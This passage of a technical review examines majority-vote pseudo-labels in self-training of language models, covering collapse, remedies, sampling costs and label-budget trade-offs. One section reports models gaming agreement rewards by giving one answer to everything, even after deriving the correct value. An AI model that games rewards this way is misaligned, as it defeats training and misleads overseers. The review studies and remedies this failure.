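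### How a wrong label can give useful rewards

A wrong label doesn't make every reward wrong. Suppose that five of 32 solutions share one wrong answer, two are correct, and the other 25 are spread across other wrong answers. The vote picks the shared wrong answer as the label, but the 25 other wrong solutions still correctly get a reward of zero, so 78% of the rewards are correct. According to *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), Zuo and colleagues call this effect a "lucky hit".

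Lucky hits disappear as agreement on a wrong answer rises. In an example from Shen and colleagues, 18 of 32 solutions share a wrong answer, ten are correct and four give other wrong answers. Only those four, 12.5% of the total, get the right reward.

The share of correct rewards also says little about the direction of the update. Zuo and colleagues used a common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out what this does to weak majorities. If a share *f* of the solutions match the label, each of them gets the weight

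$$\hat A^{+} = \frac{1-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

The weight of each matching solution is 3 when 10% of the solutions match, 1 when half do, and 0.33 when 90% do. In the example with five matching answers, each gets a weight of 2.3, and every other solution, including the two correct ones, gets −0.43. The lucky hits therefore penalize the scattered wrong answers only lightly, and the correct answers receive the same penalty.

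A weak majority also has fewer solutions to reward. At agreement $f$, the combined weight of the rewarded solutions as a share of the group is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, which is 0.3 at 10% agreement and 0.5 at 50%. Weak majorities don't dominate training, but dividing by the standard deviation makes them count for more. Without that division, the two figures would be 0.09 and 0.25.

At the other extreme, when all the solutions reach the same answer, they get the same reward, so every weight is zero and the question stops affecting the model. If that answer is wrong, the vote does nothing to correct it.

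### Agreement rises while accuracy falls

Shen and colleagues illustrate the feedback with an example in which each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer and keeps the other answers in the same proportions to one another.

| Round | Share giving the wrong majority answer | Share giving the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 56% | 31% |
| 1 | 72% | 20% |
| 2 | 84% | 12% |
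| 3 | 91% | 6% |

If the 18 matching answers had been correct, the same process would have raised accuracy from 56% to 91%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves the limiting case, in which rewarding the model's most probable answer drives that answer's probability to 1 whether or not it is correct.

This process makes each question's first majority answer permanent. That would usually raise average accuracy, because a majority answer tends to be correct more often than a single answer, but experiments have also found a more general collapse. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three sets of mathematics problems and compared it with the same model trained on true answers. They tested both on held-out AIME and AMC problems.

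At first, the self-trained model improved about as fast as the model trained on true answers. Its best accuracy matched the other model's on two of the training sets and was roughly double its starting accuracy on all three. But on DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. Accuracy collapsed similarly on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

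The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. By then, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost any question. Shafayat and colleagues explain that a model can earn the maximum reward by giving one answer to everything, since all its solutions then agree. At 16 problems per update, the decline on DAPO began before the model had gone through the problems once, so it can't have come from repeatedly rewarding the same wrong answer to the same problem.

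*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of a model whose majority answers no longer reflected its ability to solve problems. After 846 updates on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for a question about a spinning wheel and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward.

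This kind of collapse seems to depend on how many problems the model trains on. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that small datasets prevent it. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) suggests that adding problems makes the model settle on each answer more slowly but doesn't slow the growth of a tendency shared by all problems. With more data, the shared tendency therefore has time to become dominant. The paper also describes an opposing effect, in which learning carries over between problems and extra data can stop causing collapse.

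### Correct answers that lose the vote

Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each problem through TTRL with three models. Overall, the models solved 44.5% of problems both before and after TTRL. They got worse on another 21.6%, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The paper concludes that TTRL mostly makes models more consistent on problems they can already solve.

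The damage was concentrated in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B. On MATH-500, it got worse on 53.8% of the problems and learned 0.2%, whereas Qwen3-4B got worse on 0.8% and learned 0.4%. Yet Llama's overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If it could no longer solve any of the 53.8%, its accuracy could not have exceeded 46.2%, so it probably still solved many of them some of the time.

On the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer won about 58% of the majority votes held early in training and almost none of those in the final third. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the extinction window. They track it with the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one update to the next. The flip rate can be measured without true labels. It rises early, while answers still compete, and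 falls before accuracy does. But it would also fall if the model settled on correct answers, so a low flip rate could mean either outcome.

### Too few samples or the wrong majority

A majority label can be wrong because the sample was unlucky or because the model really does prefer a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two for questions with two possible answers. Let *B* be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *V* be the probability that a vote over *m* samples picks the less probable answer. The probability of a wrong label is then

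$$U = B + (1 - 2B)V, \qquad V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2},$$

where *ρ* is the probability that a single sample is correct. More samples shrink *V* but leave *B* unchanged. If the model prefers the wrong answer on 30% of the questions, no number of samples can bring the share of wrong labels below 30%.

In one run, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Its majority answers were almost all wrong from the start. Average agreement still rose steadily towards 1, while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The same model's accuracy fell much further on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where TTRL cut it from 39.5% to 10.9%.

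These results also matter for choosing a weak supervisor, because if a supervisor was trained on its own majority answers, its repeated answers may agree on nearly every question. Agreement would then do little to separate its good labels from its bad ones.

### Remedies that reuse the model's own answers

In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) distinguish rewards based on a model's own certainty or the agreement among its answers from rewards based on outside evidence, such as the result of running a program. They warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they rely less on independent evidence. The proposed remedies can be divided in the same way.

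Yan and colleagues' method rewards the majority answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalises answers that have less than 12.5% of the votes and come from solutions whose tokens had unusually high uncertainty, on the assumption that such answers are probably wrong even when the right answer is unknown.

With 32 samples per question, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks to 49.3%, compared with 41.6% for TTRL. Most of the difference came from Minerva, a set of science problems on which TTRL broke down during training. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain over TTRL was 2.8 points, nearly all of it from AIME 2025.

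Abstaining was not enough by itself. When Yan and colleagues removed the penalties, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 8.4% to 1.2%, below its 1.9% before training. The method can also abstain too often. On Minerva, the same model scored 29.5% with the full method and 31.6% with TTRL. Yan and colleagues think that the model lacked the necessary physics, and that correct answers in slightly different forms split the vote, so the method withheld too many rewards.

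Wang, Wang and colleagues keep the weak majorities but update the model on them more cautiously. They also store the solutions to a question once they become unanimous, and train on them again if a later vote disagrees. They report matching or beating the best of three earlier methods in 24 of 30 tests. That count appears to include two tests on AIME 2025 in which every method, including theirs, collapsed.

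Lin and colleagues also use the history of the votes. Their method reduces rewards while the majority answer keeps changing, gives small rewards to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and often skips questions that were once contested but have since settled. For Llama-3.2-3B, this cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. Its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1% with TTRL to 29.2%, while that of the stronger Qwen3-4B rose from 57.6% to 59.7%.

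All three methods can limit the harm from unstable votes, but none can identify a wrong answer that the model strongly prefers. The 18–10 vote in Shen and colleagues' example passes both of Yan and colleagues' tests, because the wrong answer has 56% of the votes and a 25-point lead. Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that correcting such a majority generally requires outside information.

### Remedies that add outside information

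Running a program is one source of such information. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, have a language model translate the calculations in each solution into Python code. If the code's output matches the solution's final answer, the solution gets more than one vote (five in their best setting). In the 18–10 example, if the check confirmed five of the ten correct solutions and two of the 18 wrong ones, the correct answer would win by 30 votes to 26.

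Giving extra votes to solutions confirmed by code beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and mathematics benchmark. The largest relative gain was for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. Discarding every unconfirmed solution worked less well. The check was right only about 73% of the time. Code can catch arithmetic errors, but if it repeats a solution's misreading of the problem, it will confirm the wrong answer.

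Part of the gain came from using a separate model to write the code. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B checked its own solutions, its accuracy was 16.7%, though two other models kept almost all of their gains when they did the same. Liao and colleagues also found that a very weak checker could make the labels less stable than they were under ordinary voting.

Checking the votes helped much more on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, whose answers a solver program can verify. TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while checked votes raised it to 78.5%. Many weak-labelling tasks, such as judging whether a text is harmful, have no comparable check.

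Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of true labels to find when accuracy peaks and stopping training then. This avoids the collapse but doesn't correct any labels. Shen and colleagues instead use labelled questions to train a second model, called a rectifier, to recognise correct solutions. The training emphasises wrong majority answers and correct minority answers. During self-training on other questions, the rectifier checks the most common answer, then the runner-up if it rejects the first. If it accepts neither, no solution gets a reward.

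Shen and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on the same 92,160 solutions. The rectifier cut the number of wrong rewards from 5,100 to 3,365. Rewards for incorrect solutions fell by 73%, although more correct solutions went unrewarded. Final accuracy was higher with the rectifier than with TTRL in all nine tests.

The improvement depended partly on the size of the rectifier. For Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024, a rectifier of the same size raised accuracy from 20.2% to 21.5%, and one with 4 billion parameters raised it to 24.8%.

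## The inference cost of agreement and how to lower it

Voting is expensive even without a rectifier or a code checker. TTRL samples 64 solutions to a question each time the question comes up, and Ding's students drew 50 answers per question. Someone who only wants to filter weak labels can use fewer, but every answer after the first adds to the cost. With *N* items, *k* answers to each and *T* tokens per answer, the supervisor has to write

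$$N \times k \times T$$

tokens. For 10,000 items and 300 tokens per answer, ten answers each take 30 million tokens and one answer each takes 3 million.

Semantic entropy also needs two entailment checks for each pair of answers it compares. Ten answers need 18 checks if they all mean the same thing and $k(k-1) = 90$ if they all have different meanings. Using prompt variants adds the work of writing the paraphrases.

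### A budget for 10,000 items

A common rule of thumb is that a model performs about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about 6 for each token it trains on. The table applies this rule to a supervisor with 7 billion parameters and a student with 70 billion. The student trains on one 300-token answer per item. The entailment model has 0.4 billion parameters and reads 100 tokens per check. The supervisor writes the paraphrases, which are 100 tokens each.

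| Step | Tokens | Operations | Share of one training epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per item | 3 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3% |
| Ten answers per item | 30 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 33% |
| Entailment checks, at most | 90 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 6% |
| Nine paraphrases per item | 9 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 10% |
| Training the student for one epoch | 3 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 100% |

The table leaves out the compute needed to read the questions. A server can read a prompt once for ten samples, but it must read each paraphrase separately. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes the paraphrases, writing them takes as much compute as the whole epoch (one pass through the training data).

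If the supervisor has *W* parameters and the student *S*, and both process the same number of tokens per answer, sampling costs

$$\frac{2kW}{6S} = \frac{k}{3} \times \frac{W}{S}$$

epochs. Ten answers from a supervisor a tenth of the student's size therefore cost a third of an epoch. A filter can even pay for itself. If it drops half of the items, it saves half an epoch of training, while the nine extra answers cost only 30% of one. Guo and Yang's students trained on several versions of each kept item, which uses up that saving.

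Drawing ten answers to each question from a supervisor as large as the student takes as much computation as 3.3 epochs of student training. The small supervisor needs the same amount if it reasons for 3,000 tokens per answer and the student trains on only 300. Operation counts are an imperfect guide to price, because generating text one token at a time often uses hardware less efficiently than training does. *Escape Sky-high Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of drawing 64 answers from GPT-4 to every problem in the MATH dataset at about $2,000.

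With human supervisors, labour can easily cost more than computation. Ten labels from people cost about ten times as much as one.

### Precision is not accuracy

Extra answers also bring diminishing returns. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *r* be the correlation between two answers to the same item, measured across the dataset. If one answer's score has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of *k* answers has variance

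$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right).$$

If the correlation between answers is *r* = 0.5, averaging ten answers leaves 55% of the variance of a single answer, and averaging a hundred leaves 50.5%. Averaging more answers can never remove more than half of the variance.

Samples from one prompt are independent for any given item, but across a dataset they are correlated because the supervisor is less accurate on some items than on others. If it answers yes-or-no questions correctly 85% of the time on half of the items and 15% of the time on the other half, the correlation in correctness between two answers to the same item is 0.49. Repeated sampling averages out the random variation between answers but not the difference in accuracy between the two halves.

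More samples don't help find the wrong labels in this example, because the supervisor gives its most common answer 85% of the time in both halves. They give a more precise estimate of that rate, but learning more about which labels are correct requires other information.

### Stopping when the vote is settled

If the first few answers are identical, more answers are unlikely to change the label. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, turned this into a stopping rule called Adaptive-Consistency. After each answer, the method takes the number of votes for the leading answer, $v_1$, and for the runner-up, $v_2$. It then calculates the probability that the leader really is the more likely of the two, assuming that every split between them was equally plausible at the start:

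$$P = \frac{\int_0^{1/2} q^{v_2}(1-q)^{v_1}\,dq}{\int_0^{1} q^{v_2}(1-q)^{v_1}\,dq}.$$

Here *q* is the runner-up's probability divided by the combined probability of the top two answers. Sampling stops when *P* exceeds 0.95 or the number of answers reaches a maximum, usually 40. Four identical answers are enough, since they give *P* = 0.97. If the runner-up has one vote, the leader needs six, and if it has two, the leader needs eight.

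Across 17 datasets and three models, Aggarwal and colleagues' method reduced the number of answers sampled by a factor of 3.3 on average and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. GPT-3.5-Turbo used 10.0 answers per question instead of 40, and Vicuna-13B, the least accurate of the three models, used 21.7. The researchers expect the method to fail wherever ordinary voting fails.

Li, Yuan and colleagues use a simpler rule. Their method, early-stopping self-consistency, draws answers in batches of five, or eight for MATH, and stops when all the answers in a batch agree. If it reaches the maximum number of answers without such a batch, it takes a vote over all of them. The table compares its results with a vote that always uses the maximum number of answers, and with a vote that uses early stopping's average number of answers for every question.

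| Model and dataset | Maximum answers | Average used | Accuracy, maximum | Accuracy, early stopping | Accuracy, same average for every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 40 | 8.0 | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4, MATH | 64 | 42.4 | 60.3% | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 40 | 14.7 | 85.7% | 85.7% | 84.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 40 | 31.2 | 21.8% | 21.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, MATH | 64 | 62.5 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

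The savings are largest for a strong model on easy questions and almost disappear for a weak model on hard ones, so a weak supervisor may save much less than the headline figures. The last column also shows that most of the saving comes from drawing fewer answers overall, regardless of how they are divided among questions. Aggarwal and colleagues found a larger benefit from dividing answers unevenly on GSM8K, where their method was about 3% more accurate than ordinary voting at an average of ten answers per question.

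*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* simulated early stopping on the answers that Ding's students had already collected. Stopping at a consensus used an average of 19.8 answers per question instead of 50. The share of wrong majority answers was 60.3% either way, so the other 30 or so answers had not made the labels more accurate. For gpt-4.1-mini with chain of thought, early stopping used 82% fewer answers. Ding concludes that agreement is useful for deciding where to use computation even when it is a poor reason to trust an answer.

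Both stopping rules are designed to find the majority answer, so they can distort the agreement score. A supervisor that gives one answer 80% of the time will often repeat it in its first four answers. Adaptive-Consistency then stops, and the item gets an agreement score of 1. Someone filtering labels needs to know how large the lead is, as well as which answer is ahead.

A filter with a fixed threshold allows a stopping rule that avoids this problem. Suppose it keeps a label only if at least eight of ten answers match. Sampling can stop once an answer has eight votes, or once three answers differ from the most common one, because no answer can then reach eight. The filter keeps the same labels as it would with all ten answers. Sampling stops after four answers if they all differ from one another, but every kept item still needs at least eight.

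### Weighting the votes

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* adds information to each vote instead of changing the number of votes. Its method, confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), has the model judge each of its sampled solutions and gives more weight to the solutions it is more confident about. If solution *i* ends in answer $a_i$ and has confidence $c_i$, the chosen answer is

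$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}.$$

The constant *T* controls how much confidence matters. A very large value gives every solution the same weight, as in ordinary voting, and a very small one selects the single most confident solution.

The paper tested nine models on four sets of reasoning questions. With P(True) as the confidence score, ten weighted answers were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones on average. Ten answers matched 14.6 unweighted ones when weighted by average token probability, and 14.4 when weighted by a stated confidence from 0 to 100. Computing P(True) adds little compute, because the model reads about 20 more tokens and writes one, after a solution that is typically hundreds of tokens long. However, the researchers chose *T* for each model and confidence method using a tenth of the questions. Without that step, ten answers weighted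 by P(True) matched 14.8 unweighted ones.

P(True) adds a modest amount of information. Given a right and a wrong solution to the same question, it was higher for the right one 62.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With ten answers, the weighted vote was only 1.1% more accurate, in relative terms, than the unweighted vote. Accuracy rises slowly with additional answers at that point, so an unweighted vote needs many more answers to match even a small gain.

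A good score for weighting votes may be a poor one for filtering labels, because voting requires a score that separates right from wrong answers to the same question, while filtering compares labels on different questions. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, a yes-or-no statement of confidence had the lowest calibration error of the four methods tested but helped the vote least. The experiments measured whether the weighted vote chose the right answer, not whether the winner's share of the weight is a better reliability score than plain agreement.

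### Estimating semantic entropy from fewer answers

The Bayesian estimator described earlier reduces the number of answers needed to estimate semantic entropy. Ciosek and colleagues also used it to decide when to stop sampling, which they do once the variance of the entropy estimate falls below a chosen level, so harder questions get more answers. The method can start from a single answer, which needs no grouping and so no entailment check.

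For Llama 2 on SVAMP, a set of simple mathematics problems, the Bayesian estimate had an AUROC of 0.855 with two answers and 0.871 with five, while the count-based estimate rose from 0.748 to 0.849. For a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on real search queries, however, P(True), which takes less compute, scored 0.731, compared with 0.705 for the Bayesian estimate from two answers.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid repeated sampling on most items. They sample ten answers to each training question, compute the semantic entropy and classify it as high or low. They then train a linear probe to predict this class from the model's hidden states (its internal activations). No step requires true labels. Once trained, the probe needs only one generated answer, or a single pass over the question with no answer generated.

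For example, someone with 10,000 items could train a probe on 1,000 of them, drawing one main answer and ten samples for each, and then draw one answer for each of the other 9,000. This takes 20,000 answers instead of the 100,000 needed to sample every item ten times.

The probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.95. They detected wrong answers less well than full sampling did. But on tasks absent from the training data, they beat probes that Kossen and colleagues had trained directly on correctness, by 0.08 to 0.11 in AUROC for short answers from three small models.

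A probe may also learn a simpler signal than uncertainty. On a set of biomedical questions, it could do well just by recognising yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they have few possible answers. A filter that used this probe on a mixed dataset could favour yes-or-no questions whether or not their labels were better. And since the probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, even a perfect probe would rate wrong answers as reliable if the model repeated them consistently.

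The methods differ in the access they require:

| Method | Reported saving | Access to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-Consistency | 3.3 times fewer answers | Answers only |
| Early-stopping self-consistency | 2 to 84% fewer answers | Answers only |
| CISC with stated confidence | 10 answers match 14.4 | Answers and a follow-up question |
| CISC with P(True) | 10 answers match 18.6 | Token probabilities |
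| Bayesian semantic entropy | 59% of the usual answers | Probability of each sampled text |
| Semantic entropy probes | 1 answer instead of about 10, after training | Hidden states |

Only the first three could work with a person or a model that returns just text. But small supervisors are often openly available models, so access to their probabilities and hidden states may not be a problem.

### Other uses of the same money

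Ten answers to each of 10,000 items cost as much as one answer to each of 100,000. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) considers the same trade-off for human labellers, with a budget of 12,000 annotations that can cover 12,000 items once or 4,000 items three times. If each annotation is independently right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, annotating once gives 12,000 labels that are 70% correct, while a majority vote of three gives 4,000 labels that are 78% correct.

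In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) derived a bound on the trained model's error. The bound implies that labelling many items once is better than labelling fewer items repeatedly, provided that unlabelled items are free and workers are good enough. Their experiments on image datasets supported this. Their method estimates each worker's reliability from how often the worker disagrees with the model during training.

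*ActiveLab* (2023) found that relabelling some items appeared vital when more than 20% of labels were wrong. It started with 500 labelled examples and a pool of 1,500 unlabelled ones, and chose which items needed another label.

Neither result transfers directly to a weak supervisor. Khetan and colleagues assume that a worker's chance of error depends on the correct class but not on the particular item, whereas a weak supervisor fails on particular kinds of item. *ActiveLab* gets its extra labels from several annotators, who can correct one another in a way that repeated samples from one model can't. Training on more items also takes more compute. In the budget above, an epoch on 100,000 items takes ten times as much compute as one on 10,000.

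Another option is to get the labels from a stronger model. One answer from a model with 70 billion parameters takes about as much compute as ten answers of the same length from a model with 7 billion. But a larger model isn't always a better labeller. In Ding's data, the majority answer was correct 40% of the time when gpt-4.1-mini answered every question and 33% when the larger gpt-4.1 did. Sending only the low-agreement questions to a larger model gave at most 36%.

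*Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) compared training data sampled from a weaker, cheaper model with data from a stronger one at equal sampling cost. The weaker model's data trained better reasoners, with relative gains of up to 31.6%. The weaker model could produce more solutions for the same money, and these were more varied. This supports sampling many answers from a small model as training examples, but the paper doesn't test using those answers to measure agreement.

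The money could also buy answers from a second supervisor, which helps to the extent that the two make different errors. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between answers from the same supervisor and 0.3 between answers from different ones. The average of five answers from each supervisor then has 45% of the variance of a single answer. The average of ten answers from one supervisor has 55%, and adding more answers from that supervisor can't reduce it below 50%.

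Finally, someone could spend the money on checking labels. Suppose that about 6% of the high-agreement labels are wrong. Estimating that rate to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.06 \times 0.94}{0.02^2} \approx 540$$

labels, drawn at random from those the filter keeps. If the rate were 30%, the same precision would take about 2,000. Nine extra answers to each of 10,000 items come to 90,000 answers, so 540 checks cost less if each check costs less than 167 answers. The checks reveal how many of the kept labels are wrong, including stable errors, which no number of extra answers can do.

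Checked labels can also train the student. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) compared weak and high-quality labels at equal budgets. They priced a high-quality label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10. These are not real dollars, because they had in mind problems where a good label costs far more than that. The weak labels came from a model with half a billion parameters. The student, Llama-3-8B, trained first on weak labels and then on high-quality ones. The table gives the best mix they found at each budget, averaged over three sets of yes-or-no questions.

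| Budget | Student's accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Weak labels were the best purchase only when the budget was small. With a medium budget, a mixture did better than either kind of label alone, and with a large budget it was best to buy no weak labels. Improving the prompts also helped, as adding two weakly labelled examples to each one raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at the $65 budget.

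Stronger students seemed to need fewer good labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on exam questions from MMLU after training on ten high-quality examples, although OpenAI's training methods may have contributed. If this holds more widely, a small set of checked labels becomes a stronger alternative to repeated sampling as students improve.

Mallen and Belrose did not query the weak supervisor repeatedly or filter its labels by agreement. No study seems to have compared these methods with spending the same budget on more items, a different supervisor or checked labels.
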